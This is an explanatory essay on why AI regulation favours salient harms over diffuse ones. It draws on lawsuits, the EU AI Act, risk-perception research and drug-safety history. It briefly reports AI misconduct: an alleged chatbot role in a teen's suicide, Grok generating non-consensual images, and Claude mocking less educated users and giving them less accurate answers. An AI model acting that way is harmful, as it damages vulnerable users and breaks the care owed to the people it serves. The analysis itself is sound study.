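# Why regulators attend to dramatic AI harms over diffuse harms to vulnerable groups

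## The claim, and what it means for a harm to be dramatic or diffuse

AI regulation is the set of statutes, agency rules and court decisions that limit how companies and public bodies build and use AI. Governments regulate some uses of AI more strictly than others, and people disagree about why. One explanation is that regulators respond more to how noticeable a harm is than to how large it is. If so, small, slow and widely spread harms will tend to escape regulation, including many that fall on the old, the young, the poor or the ill.

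Two cases from 2025 show the contrast. In April, Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide. In August his parents sued OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and filed his conversations with it as evidence. They alleged that ChatGPT had systematically isolated him from his family, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. It says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had been at risk for years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). In December 2026 families were still arguing in a San Francisco court over whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible for such deaths, as KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) reports.

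The other case concerns groceries. Lozo (2025), in *Instacart may be jacking up your grocery prices using AI, study shows*, describes a study in which a consumer organisation and a progressive think tank had about 200 volunteers check the prices of 20 items on Instacart, a delivery service. Three-quarters of the products carried more than one price. Eggs cost some shoppers $3.99 and others $4.79, according to slides on the study that UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, has put online. A shopper looking at one screen could not have noticed the difference. Groundwork Collaborative's *New Report Exposes Instacart's Hidden Price Games*, a press release from the think tank, puts the possible cost at about $1,200 a year for a household of four and the number of shoppers in the experiments in the millions. That cost is a campaigning group's projection and is probably high. Instacart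 says that it assigns customers to price tests at random, and if so, a household that overpays for eggs one week may underpay for cereal the next. It is hard to say which households lost money over a year, or how much.

More exactly, the claim is that when two harms are equally large, regulators are more likely to act on the more salient one, and to act on it sooner. The harms must be equally large because, if dramatic harms were usually larger, regulators could attend to them first without any bias towards drama, and a list of laws that followed shocking deaths would not prove the claim.

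Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) present a recent version of this claim, which they call the Trajectory Neglect Thesis, in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*. They argue that people who assess AI safety by looking for vivid catastrophes and identifiable incidents will underestimate harms that build up through everyday use. The main example in their position paper is a hypothetical user who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply looks acceptable when read alone.

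### The terms

*Salience* is how readily people notice, picture and remember a harm, whatever its size. *Magnitude* is the number of people the harm affects, times how badly it affects each of them, times how likely it is.

A *dramatic harm* is a distinct event with an identifiable victim and an apparent cause. The cause need only be apparent, so Raine's death is dramatic in this sense whether or not a court finds that ChatGPT contributed to it. A *diffuse harm* spreads over many people or a long time, so that no single case stands out and nobody can confidently trace one to its cause. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, describe a closely related category, the "standing condition", which is an ongoing, low-severity harm across a large population, with no clear beginning or end.

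One product can cause both kinds of harm. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, some 500,000 people, show signs of serious mental distress. Many of them would presumably show those signs without ChatGPT. Any distress that ChatGPT does cause or worsen across this group is a diffuse harm, whereas the individual deaths over which families are suing are dramatic.

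Measurement, as well as drama, can draw attention to a harm. Volunteers for the Groundwork Collaborative had compared the egg prices, and in August 2026 its president, Owens, testified on AI-driven pricing before a US Senate subcommittee (Owens 2026, *Your Data, Their Profit*). A hearing is far short of a law, but the subject got one without a death or a famous victim.

A *vulnerable group* consists of people who are less able than others to notice, avoid, prove or protest a harm, because of age, illness, poverty or dependence. Their losses need not be larger than anyone else's. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) tested three language models from an earlier generation of chatbots and found that they answered less accurately when the person asking seemed to have little education or to be a non-native speaker of English. One of them, Claude, also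 used condescending or mocking language in about 44% of its refusals to less educated users, compared with under 1% for highly educated ones. A user could take a screenshot of the mockery, but someone who receives a less accurate answer never sees the better one, and the loss of accuracy shows up only when somebody compares many answers.

A harm is dramatic if people can easily picture or remember it, whereas "catastrophic" describes its magnitude. People may neglect a catastrophe that has never happened for much the same reason that they neglect a slow harm, since both lack an identifiable victim and an event to remember. Li and colleagues instead count imagined catastrophes, such as nuclear war and pandemics, among the vivid scenarios that draw attention away from slow harms, because people can picture them concretely. The disagreement is smaller than it looks because some catastrophes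 are much easier to picture than others.

### Individual, collective and societal harm

Harms differ in whose interests they set back, as well as in how many people they affect. In *Beyond the individual*, the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha (2021) defines harm as a wrongful setback to an interest and distinguishes three kinds by who holds the interest. Her example is a biased facial recognition system. When the system leads to discrimination against one person of colour, that person suffers *individual harm*. *Collective harm* is the sum of these harms across all the people of colour subject to the system, who may be strangers to one another. *Societal harm* is a setback to the interest that everybody shares, including people the system never scans, in living in a society that treats its citizens equally. Smuha holds that societal harm goes beyond the sum of the individual harms.

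Smuha's kinds of harm cut across the division into dramatic and diffuse. A train crash is a dramatic collective harm, and the grocery prices are a diffuse one if they wrong anybody, though a random price test is not obviously a wrong. Societal harm comes closest to being diffuse by nature because, on her account, it tends to appear late and to come from repeating a practice more than from any single use.

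Smuha also explains why individuals rarely challenge such practices themselves. Often they do not know about the harm or cannot demonstrate it, which she calls the knowledge gap problem. In other cases they know about it, but the loss is too small to justify a challenge, which she calls the threshold problem. An overcharged grocery shopper faces both problems.

### A worked example of expected harm

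Magnitude, defined as above, is an expected value:

expected harm = people exposed × chance of harm to each × loss to each person harmed

Suppose two hypothetical products have a million users each, and we measure the harm they do in days of healthy life lost. One is a chatbot that, in a year, contributes to the death of one young user who would otherwise have had 60 more healthy years. The other is a health-advice app whose answers are slightly worse than they should be, so one user in ten stays ill for a day longer.

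| Product | People exposed | Chance for each, per year | Loss to each person harmed | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 21,900 days (60 years) | 21,900 days |
| Health app | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 day | 100,000 days |

The app does about four and a half times as much harm, though none of the 100,000 people it harms could tell the extra day from bad luck. But the chatbot would do slightly more harm than the app if the extra illness lasted five hours instead of a day, and few regulators have good enough data on recovery times to tell the difference. So even someone who wants to rank harms strictly by magnitude will often have to guess how large the diffuse ones are.

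The total is also different from the rate per use. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) includes a case study of conversational AI and self-harm in which estimated incidents rose between two periods, but use rose faster, so the estimated rate per use fell. A regulator would conclude that the systems were becoming more dangerous if they looked only at the total, and less dangerous if they looked only at the rate.

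Sums of this kind leave out fairness, because they count a day lost by a healthy thirty-year-old the same as a day lost by a pensioner who lives alone. They also leave out irreversibility, except that a permanent loss counts as a longer one. Nobody can reverse a death the way a company can refund an overcharge. Gomez and colleagues make irreversibility a separate test in their scheme for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. The table has no row for societal harm in Smuha's sense, because that harm is not a sum over individuals.

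Other omissions come from trying to quantify harm. In *Regulating the Risks of AI*, a 2023 law review article, Kaminski argues that regulating by risk tends to obscure certain harms and people, typically harms that are hard to quantify and people at the margins of society. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, adds that nobody can calculate the probabilities of harm for some AI technologies. Some people also object to adding up harms to different people, because they deny that any number of one-day illnesses could outweigh the death of a child.

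Of these objections, irreversibility and the refusal to add small losses together are reasons to attend to the death, while fairness and the harms that nobody has counted are more often reasons to attend to the app.

### A factual claim and an evaluative one

The claim about salience therefore has two parts, which need separate tests. The factual part is that regulators' attention does not match the size of the harms. Testing it requires estimates of the size of various AI harms and a record of which ones led to rules, and when. The evaluative part is that this mismatch is a mistake. Testing that requires a standard for what regulators ought to attend to, and expected harm is only one candidate.

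One can accept the factual part of the claim and reject the evaluative part. A legislator who acts on a teenager's death before a pricing scheme may believe that no amount of overcharging is as bad as a death, or may think the chat logs show something specific that a law could forbid. Neither reason is foolish. Regulators could also match their attention closely to the size of each harm and still misplace it, for instance if harms to people who cannot protect themselves deserve more weight than their size alone suggests.

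The factual part is hard to test because salience also affects the data. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) analyses 1,331 AI incidents involving children, drawn from three public databases that rely largely on news, legal and regulatory reports. According to the study, this method favours acute and alarming events, and slow harms such as growing dependency are probably undercounted. Anyone who used such a database to estimate the size of harms would find that the salient harms were the large ones, and would give regulators too much credit for attending to them.

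### Who regulates AI, and how the EU AI Act sorts uses

Legislatures regulate AI by passing statutes, agencies by enforcing them and filling in the detail, and courts by deciding lawsuits. Private people can bring these lawsuits, as in the Raine case, and so can public officials. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that many of the accusations echo earlier ones against Meta. A judgment or settlement can change how a company behaves without any new statute, so counting only statutes would miss part of what regulators do.

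The European Union's AI Act is the first comprehensive law on AI, and it sorts uses by risk in advance. European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, sets out four levels:

- *Unacceptable risk.* The Act prohibits nine practices, among them social scoring and the harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities.
- *High risk.* These uses are lawful under strict requirements. They include scoring exams, sorting job applications and deciding who can get a loan.
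- *Limited risk.* Providers have duties of transparency, such as telling users that they are dealing with an AI system.
- *Minimal or no risk.* The vast majority of systems fall here, and few or no rules apply to them.

*Risk levels*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the Act's definition of risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The number of people harmed is not a separate factor. Unless officials count that number as part of severity, a rare, grave harm can outrank a common, slight one that does more harm in total.

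Even so, the high-risk list is evidence against the claim. Unfair exam scores and loan refusals are mostly diffuse harms, and legislators put them on the list without waiting for a death. Events in 2026 fit the claim better. In June the EU passed an amending law that postponed the high-risk rules for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Council of the EU, *Artificial Intelligence*, press release). *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists education, employment and access to essential services among the fields affected by the delay. The same law added a ninth prohibition, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. This ban took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026), a year before the postponed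 rules.

This is suggestive, but it doesn't separate how dramatic a harm is from how large it is. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that the chatbot Grok alone produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at its peak, so the harm was large as well as shocking. A flat ban also takes less preparation than a system of assessments and technical requirements, so it might well have come first anyway.

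### From a harm to a rule

A harm usually passes through four stages before it leads to a rule. Somebody has to notice it and then prove, to whatever standard applies, that an AI system caused it. Journalists or campaigners publicise it, and then legislators, an agency or a court make a rule. The order can vary. Newspapers around the world covered the Raine case long before any court had weighed the evidence.

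Small disadvantages compound over these four stages. If a diffuse harm is half as likely as a dramatic harm of the same magnitude to get through each stage, it is one-sixteenth as likely to end in a rule. A gap of that size could arise even if legislators weighed every harm that reached them fairly, because most diffuse harms would never reach them.

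## How people judge risks: dread, memorable examples and single victims

At each stage in turning concern about a harm into a rule, somebody has to judge how serious the harm is, usually without good data. Psychologists have studied such judgements since the 1970s, and the claim about salience relies on their findings. Some of these are well supported, but the most famous, that people will do more for a single named victim than for a crowd, has held up poorly in recent tests.

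### Rating hazards: dread and the unknown

The American psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues wanted to know why the public feared some technologies that experts considered fairly safe. Their psychometric method starts with a list of hazards, such as nuclear power, X-rays and bicycles. Volunteers rate how risky each hazard is overall and also rate it on qualities such as whether people run the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, whether scientists understand it, and whether it kills people one at a time or many at once. The researchers average the answers to get one number per quality for each hazard.

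With factor analysis, a statistical technique, the researchers then look for qualities that rise and fall together from one hazard to the next. If the hazards that people call uncontrollable are mostly the ones they also call fatal, a single factor can stand in for both ratings. A hazard's score on a factor is, roughly, a weighted sum:

score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

Here z₁ is the hazard's rating on the first quality, rescaled so that all the qualities have the same average and spread, and w₁ is the weight of that quality in the factor. The weights come from the correlations in the data. A researcher then chooses a name for each factor that describes the qualities with the largest weights.

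In a much-cited 1987 summary, Slovic described two main factors in how people judge risks. Hazards high on *dread* seem uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal, involuntary and unfair in whom they harm. Hazards high on *unknown* seem new, hard to observe, poorly understood and slow to take effect. The higher a hazard's dread score, the riskier people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. The unknown score mattered much less. Being slow and hard to observe therefore raises a harm's unknown score, which adds little to public demand for regulation.

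People rated nuclear power at or near the extreme on almost every undesirable quality. X-rays also expose people to radiation, but people saw them as familiar and voluntary. In an early study of 30 hazards, members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest and X-rays 22nd. Experts ranked nuclear power 20th and X-rays seventh, and their rankings followed the number of deaths per year much more closely than the League members' did. Ratings of dread and lethality, together with people's own estimates of deaths, predicted the public's risk ratings almost perfectly.

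"Almost perfectly" overstates dread's predictive power a little. Averaging removes the disagreements between individuals, so dread predicts how the average person ranks hazards far better than it predicts what any one person thinks. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg pressed this objection for years. The same volunteers also supply both sets of ratings. Someone who already dislikes nuclear power may call it uncontrollable, fatal and risky all at once, and their dread rating would then partly reflect that dislike rather than explain it.

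A far larger test in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2024) supported the dread factor but gave little support to a separate unknown factor. The paper's Basel Risk Norms cover 1,004 risks, including artificial intelligence, with ratings on nine of the usual qualities. Two components again accounted for almost 80% of the variation in those ratings, but most of that came from the first, which resembles dread. The first component's correlation with perceived risk was 0.82, so it alone accounts for about two-thirds of the differences in average perceived risk (0.82² ≈ 0.67). The second component explained only slightly more than the third, fourth or fifth. Newness and unfamiliarity, which should belong to the second, correlated at least as strongly with the first.

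*Dread* may be several things. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) applied nine standard questions to Americans' views of Covid-19, mpox and the vaccines against each. Catastrophic impact, fatal consequences and the feeling of dread grouped together in all four cases, but lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a separate, third factor in two. The study analysed each hazard separately, so its factors describe differences between people. Slovic's factors describe differences between hazards, and the two need not match. The split still matters for AI because an algorithm that marks exams or sets benefits is often imposed on people and hard for them to control, yet it is rarely fatal, and it isn't obvious that they would dread it.

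Dread also doesn't explain people's reactions to every dramatic harm. Suicides that a chatbot contributes to happen one at a time, so the chatbot ranks low on the scale for catastrophe, as bicycles do. If people react strongly to the death of Adam Raine, catastrophic potential is probably not the reason.

### Memorable examples

In 1973, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the *availability heuristic*, people's tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. They asked volunteers whether certain letters, including K, appear more often as the first or the third letter of English words. Most people chose the first for most of the letters, although every letter tested is more common in third place. Words that begin with K are easier to recall than words with K as their third letter.

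How easily people recall examples can affect their judgment more than how many they recall. Norbert Schwarz and colleagues found in 1991 that people who had to recall twelve occasions on which they had behaved assertively struggled to do so, and rated themselves less assertive than people who had to recall only six.

Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and others applied the idea to causes of death in 1978. Their volunteers thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, which actually killed about 15 times as many. They overestimated deaths from tornadoes and homicide, and underestimated deaths from diabetes, asthma and stroke, which kill people one at a time and which many people survive. Part of this pattern has nothing to do with memory. People who are unsure of a set of numbers tend to overestimate the small ones, such as tornado deaths, and underestimate the large ones, such as stroke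 deaths. But even among causes of similar frequency, the volunteers still gave higher estimates for the sensational ones.

Availability, or how easily examples come to mind, is usually a good guide to how common something is, because common things are easier to recall. It misleads when something other than frequency makes examples easy or hard to recall. People easily remember a dead teenager's chat log, but an Instacart shopper who unknowingly paid the higher price for eggs has no such memory. When victims cannot notice a harm, people have no examples to recall, however many victims there are, until someone measures the harm and publishes the result. When publicity makes a danger easier to recall and recall prompts more publicity, an availability cascade can follow.

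### Large numbers and small proportions

Even people who have the right numbers may not respond to them in proportion. In the early 1990s William Desvousges and colleagues asked Americans what they would pay to stop birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. One group heard that 2,000 birds were dying each year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88.

People also tend to respond to proportions more than to totals. *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006) gives the example of a calamity that kills ten people, which causes great concern in a community of 200 but seems trivial in a population of many millions. Diffuse harms are nearly always measured against a very large population. OpenAI's estimate of distress among ChatGPT users sounds negligible when stated as 0.07% and alarming when stated as half a million people. At the other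 extreme, a single victim is the whole of his or her own reference group.

Some psychologists go further and hold that compassion falls as the number of victims rises, but the evidence for that is much weaker. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, list several recent experiments that point the other way. In one, people felt more compassion for eight children than for a single child, and in another, three adults attracted more help than one adult. It is safer to say that concern rises with the number of victims, but far too slowly. Even that would distort a regulator's comparison of one death with 100,000 small losses.

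### The identifiable victim

The *identifiable victim effect* is the supposed tendency to help a specific person more readily than a statistical one. Small and colleagues ran the best-known experiments on it. In the first, they paid 121 people at a Pennsylvania university five one-dollar bills each to fill in an unrelated survey, then gave each a letter asking them to donate to Save the Children. Some letters had a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger. Others gave figures on food shortages affecting millions of people in several African countries. People who read about Rokia gave $2.83 on average, and people who read the figures gave $1.17.

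Half of the participants first read a short lesson on the effect. The lesson cut gifts to Rokia to $1.36 and left gifts to the statistical victims almost unchanged, at $1.26. In a later experiment with 159 people, participants gave $2.38 when the letter described only Rokia, $1.14 when it contained only statistics, and $1.43 when it contained both. Small and colleagues concluded that careful thought weakens sympathy for an identified victim without creating sympathy for statistical victims. If regulators respond the same way, showing them statistics may do little to redirect their attention.

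But the two letters differed in more than identifiability. Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018) point out in *The elusive power of the individual victim* that only Rokia's letter had a photograph, told a story and explained how a gift would help her. The other letter set out its facts as bullet points, and its figures included adults, whereas Rokia was a child. In two experiments of their own, with 924 and 1,085 participants, Hart and colleagues found no significant difference between appeals about one person and appeals about many.

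They also cite older research on support for policies, which is closer to regulation than giving to charity is. In that research, stories about single victims were often less effective at winning support. The political scientist Shanto Iyengar found that Americans supported welfare more after seeing statistics on poverty than after hearing about one poor person. This may be because a story about one person leads the audience to ask what that person did wrong. Some people react the same way to parents who sue over a chatbot, asking why they were not watching their children.

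The effect nearly disappears when the studies are pooled. In 2016 Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley combined 41 results from 22 experiments and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping. Majumder and colleagues note that the three largest studies in that collection had effects close to zero, and that a later re-analysis found a correlation of 0.002 after correcting for journals' preference for positive results. Donations in the first Rokia experiment had a standard deviation of about $2, so a correlation of 0.05 would mean a difference of about 20 cents, and one of 0.002 less than a cent, compared with the $1.66 difference originally found.

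Direct attempts to repeat the experiments have gone no better. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists Maier and colleagues' attempt to repeat the Rokia study as failed. Identifying the victim explained 0.0% of the variation in responses. Majumder and colleagues repeated a related 2005 experiment about sick children who needed expensive treatment, with 1,835 participants instead of about 120. Naming and picturing a single child made no detectable difference to how much people were willing to contribute. People did seem less willing to help victims from another group than victims from their own, though the difference was clear only when there were several victims rather than one.

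The identifiable victim effect therefore gives very little support to the claim that a name and a photograph, in themselves, explain why legislators act on a teenager's death. The replications compare two versions of a short appeal, both of which tell the reader that somebody is suffering. They do not test harms that come with no appeal, as many diffuse harms do, or much stronger stimuli, such as a parent's testimony before a committee. An identified victim can also matter for reasons other than sympathy, since a court needs a plaintiff and a reporter needs someone to interview. The claim about salience would have to rest on those reasons, on availability and on dread.

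### What people think of AI

*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception and Their Differential Association with Community* (2026), a study of attitudes to AI and road safety, describes AI as typically high in novelty and low in perceived control, two traits associated with higher perceived risk. This description covers AI in general, but governments mostly regulate particular uses. If salience shapes regulation through public opinion, we would expect people to fear some uses much more than others.

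*Do Citizens Agree with the EU AI Act?* (Lima, Gil Gasiola and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,421 people in Germany, France, Spain and the United States. Each participant saw four AI systems, drawn at random from a list of 48. Participants rated the danger that each system posed to 13 rights and values, such as health, equal treatment and democracy, from 0 (no risk) to 6 (extreme risk). They then said whether the system should be banned, regulated in some way or left alone.

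On average people rated all 48 systems as moderately risky. The protection of personal data came out as most at risk, at 3.76, and the environment as least, at 2.57. Ratings barely followed the AI Act. Between systems that the Act prohibits and those it treats as minimal risk, the gap was less than one point on every right and value, and the largest, for liberty, was 0.67. Opinions on regulation were nearly as flat:

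| Legal tier under the AI Act | Want a ban | Want regulation or a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk | 9% | 89% |
| High risk | 14% | 94% |
| Unacceptable risk | 18% | 95% |

Participants may really want basic rules for every AI system, the interpretation Lima and colleagues favour. The survey's design probably also contributed to the similar answers. Each description was a single sentence, such as an AI system intended "to grade students' written exams", so people may have imagined quite different products. "Regulated in some way" is also an easy, noncommittal middle answer. Either way, opinion that varies so little between uses cannot explain why governments regulate one use years before another. If public concern is part of the explanation, it must be concern prompted by some event, which a survey of abstract descriptions would miss.

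The list included a chatbot for small talk, which counts as minimal risk, and three education systems. The systems for university admissions and exam marking are high-risk, and the one that infers students' emotions in class is illegal. The list included no systems for elder care. The risk ratings are averages for each legal tier, so they don't show whether people fear the chatbot less than the exam marker.

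Each extra point of perceived risk to equal treatment went with about two percentage points more support for a ban, compared with about one for safety and slightly less for health. This goes against the idea that fear of death drives the demand for bans, although the ratings overlap, so the exact split is uncertain. *Regulating AI-Based Remote Biometric Identification* (2024) found something similar in Germany when it studied attitudes to systems that recognise people at a distance by their faces or other features. People who were highly aware of discrimination by these systems wanted to ban them, even in uses that the draft AI Act treated only as high-risk. People who trusted AI or the police were less inclined to. Discrimination is often a diffuse harm, and at least some of the public will want strict rules against it even when no one has died.

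The best source for ratings of particular uses is *Misalignments in AI Perception* (2024), in which Brauner, Glawe and colleagues asked 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany, about 71 things that AI might do within ten years. Each person judged 15 of these for likelihood, personal risk, benefit and overall value. On a scale from −100 to +100, the public's average risk rating was 35 and the experts' was 19. Benefits influenced overall value about twice as much as risks did for the public, and about three times as much for the experts. The table gives the average risk ratings for some of the scenarios.

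| Within ten years, AI … | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| supervises our private life | 67 | 65 |
| decides on hiring, promotions and terminations | 58 | 56 |
| decides on medical treatments | 46 | 13 |
| destroys humanity | 42 | 31 |
| leads to personal loneliness | 40 | 18 |
| prefers certain groups of people | 38 | 62 |
| teaches students | 27 | 4 |
| serves as a conversation partner in elderly care | −6 | −23 |

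The public rated surveillance and automated hiring as riskier than the destruction of humanity, the most fatal and catastrophic outcome on the list. This is hard to explain if dread drives people's judgments of risk, although people also thought the destruction of humanity was unlikely and may have rated its risk lower for that reason.

Favouritism towards certain groups is the clearest case of a diffuse harm in the table, and it reverses the usual pattern. Experts were much more worried about it than the public and far more confident that it would happen. An AI researcher has probably seen measurements of biased systems, while a member of the public has probably never been able to compare two people's results. This fits the idea that availability shapes opinion, but it is only one scenario, and the experts were a convenience sample of academics who may have had other reasons to worry about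 bias.

The public rated only two of the 71 scenarios as less risky than the elderly-care companion, one about AI being humorous and the other about AI making valuable art. The same people rated loneliness caused by AI as fairly risky. They may think that a machine to talk to cures loneliness, and for some people it may. But respondents were rating risk "for you personally", and few of them, with a median age of 51, are likely to have been in care. A survey of this kind averages the views of people who would never use a product with those of the few who might depend on it. When a harm falls on a small vulnerable group, a low score may mean little more than that most people are not in that group.

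### Is dread a mistake?

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who later ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, has defended a version of the view that the public is wrong when its fears don't match the number of deaths, in *Laws of Fear* (2005) and elsewhere. He argues that strong emotion makes people attend to how bad an outcome would be and neglect how likely it is. He often cites an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee. People would pay a median of $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock and $10 to avoid a 99% chance, an increase of less than half for a risk 99 times as large. To avoid the same chances of losing $20, a less emotional outcome, they would pay $1 and $18.

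Such errors can lead to deaths. After the attacks of September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this caused about 1,500 additional road deaths in the following year. Sunstein would therefore have expert agencies check public fears against a cost-benefit analysis, so that money and attention go where they prevent the most harm.

Slovic interprets the same data differently. He accepts that laypeople can be badly wrong about the numbers, but argues that their idea of risk includes more than a count of deaths. They also care whether the victims agreed to the risk and could control it, and whether the people who bear it are the ones who benefit. A risk that a company imposes on its neighbours is worse, in one respect, than an equal risk that a mountaineer chooses.

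Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, went further in a 2006 critique of Sunstein that he wrote with Slovic and others. He argued that people's fears express their idea of a good society. Egalitarians, for example, worry about industrial pollution, while people who prize individual enterprise tend to dismiss it. Experts have political outlooks too. If he is right, an agency that sets aside the public's fears as errors is taking a side in a political argument while claiming only to correct factual mistakes.

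Sunstein's best reply is that frightened people usually make factual claims. They say that nuclear power is dangerous, not that it is safe but offends their values. Such a claim can be false, and a false belief about deaths deserves no deference even if a value led someone to it. The other side's best reply is that correct figures would not settle the matter. Two people who agree on exactly how many deaths a technology causes can still disagree about whether its makers may impose it on others, and anyone who counts only deaths assumes an answer to that question without defending it.

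Both replies seem right, and together they suggest testing whether a concern would still be justified given accurate numbers. Someone who wants to restrict companion chatbots because they believe the chatbots kill thousands of teenagers a year should reconsider if the true figure is small, but someone who objects to companies selling simulated affection to children need not. Lack of consent, lack of control and unfair distribution pass this test, while vividness fails it because a death is no worse for being easy to picture.

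These features are common in diffuse harms, especially those to vulnerable groups. A pupil cannot refuse the algorithm that marks their exam, and a care-home resident may have little say over which machine monitors them. The values Slovic finds in dread are therefore a reason for regulators to give such harms more attention than a count of losses would suggest.

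## Why slow harms are hard to detect and to prove

Even if regulators felt no dread, forgot nothing and judged harms only by their size, they would still miss many diffuse harms. A small rise in a common problem is hard to distinguish from random variation, and neither the victims nor their doctors can tell which cases are the additional ones.

### A small rise in a common illness

Suppose an app has a million users, and 10% of them would be depressed at some point in a given year without it. That 10% is the *background rate*. Using the app raises the rate of depression to 10.2%.

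cases without the app: 1,000,000 × 0.100 = 100,000

cases with the app: 1,000,000 × 0.102 = 102,000

extra cases: 102,000 − 100,000 = 2,000

chance that the app caused any one case: 2,000 ÷ 102,000 ≈ 2%

Suppose an app raises the number of its users who become depressed from 100,000 to 102,000. The 2,000 extra cases are a serious harm, but they make up only about 2% of the total. A psychiatrist with 50 depressed patients who all used the app would expect it to have caused about one of those depressions, and could not say which. The 2% figure also assumes that the app never prevents depression. If it prevented 5,000 cases and caused 7,000, the total would still be 102,000, but the chance that it caused a given case would be nearly 7%.

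A randomised trial could settle the matter in principle. Researchers would assign people by lot to use the app or go without it, and compare the two groups after a year. The number of people they need in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is the rate of depression without the app and p₂ the rate with it. The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, which means that a harmless app would set off a false alarm one time in twenty. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which means that the trial would detect a real effect of this size four times out of five. With the numbers filled in:

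n ≈ 7.85 × (0.0900 + 0.0916) ÷ (0.002)² ≈ 356,000

The whole trial would need more than 700,000 people. A more realistic trial, with 500 people in each group, could reliably detect a rise from 10% only if the rate reached about 16%. A rise that large would mean 60,000 extra cases across a million users, so a result of "no significant effect" from such a trial is compatible with a great deal of harm.

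Researchers could instead compare the medical records of a million users and a million non-users. With so many people, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of 0.2 percentage points. But the users chose the app, and if they were already slightly lonelier than other people, that alone could produce the gap. More records would not fix this. The company could avoid both problems by randomising a feature among its own users, but outsiders usually can't.

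Harm is much easier to detect and prove when the background rate is low. Suppose the app caused 2,000 cases, among its million users, of a condition that normally affects one person in 100,000. Doctors would expect ten cases and see 2,010. The app would be responsible for more than 99% of them, and a trial would need only about 4,000 people in each group. Doctors would probably raise the alarm long before anyone organised a trial.

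### Thalidomide and Vioxx

Medicine has a well-documented example of each kind. Thalidomide was a sedative sold in 46 countries from the late 1950s, and doctors also gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. Many of their babies had phocomelia, in which the long bones of the arm are short or missing and the hand may grow directly from the shoulder. The condition had been rare until then, according to *Helen B. Taussig (1898-1986)*, a biographical article about an American doctor who investigated the disaster. In 1961 two clinicians, Widukind Lenz in Germany and William McBride in Australia, independently traced the defects to the drug, and most countries had withdrawn it by the end of 1962. *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* (Vargesson, 2015) puts the number of affected children at more than 10,000.

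Even the dramatic harm, which two doctors could spot, took about four years to recognise, because doctors did not at first connect the early cases with the drug. Thalidomide probably also did a more diffuse harm by causing miscarriages and stillbirths. These are common anyway, so nobody has managed to count the ones it caused, and Vargesson doubts that anyone ever will.

Vioxx was a painkiller for arthritis that the American company Merck sold from 1999 to 2004. It raised the risk of heart attacks, which many of its users were likely to have anyway. In 2000, one of Merck's own trials showed that 0.5% of patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck attributed the difference to naproxen protecting the heart. In September 2004, a trial comparing Vioxx with a placebo also found a raised risk, and Merck withdrew the drug.

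Reports from doctors and patients contributed almost nothing to detecting the link between Vioxx and heart attacks. In *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018) searched the World Health Organization's global database of suspected side effects and found that it contained no report linking Vioxx to a heart attack until late 2003. The reports crossed the usual statistical threshold for a warning only in the quarter after the drug was withdrawn. Of the 2,422 heart attacks eventually reported, 93% happened before the withdrawal but were reported after it. The search covered only three diagnostic terms and may have missed some earlier reports. Still, publicity seems to have produced most of the reports, which would make their number a poor measure of how dangerous Vioxx was.

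The harm was visible in medical records that nobody was searching. Patadia and colleagues found that European databases covering 30 million people showed a strong association between Vioxx (rofecoxib) and this harm by the third quarter of 2000, although their method did not correct for other differences between users and non-users. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) used British records and a design that partly avoids this problem. It compared patients' use of Vioxx in the three months before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with the same patients' use in earlier periods. Data from the drug's first two years on the market would have been enough to show the risk.

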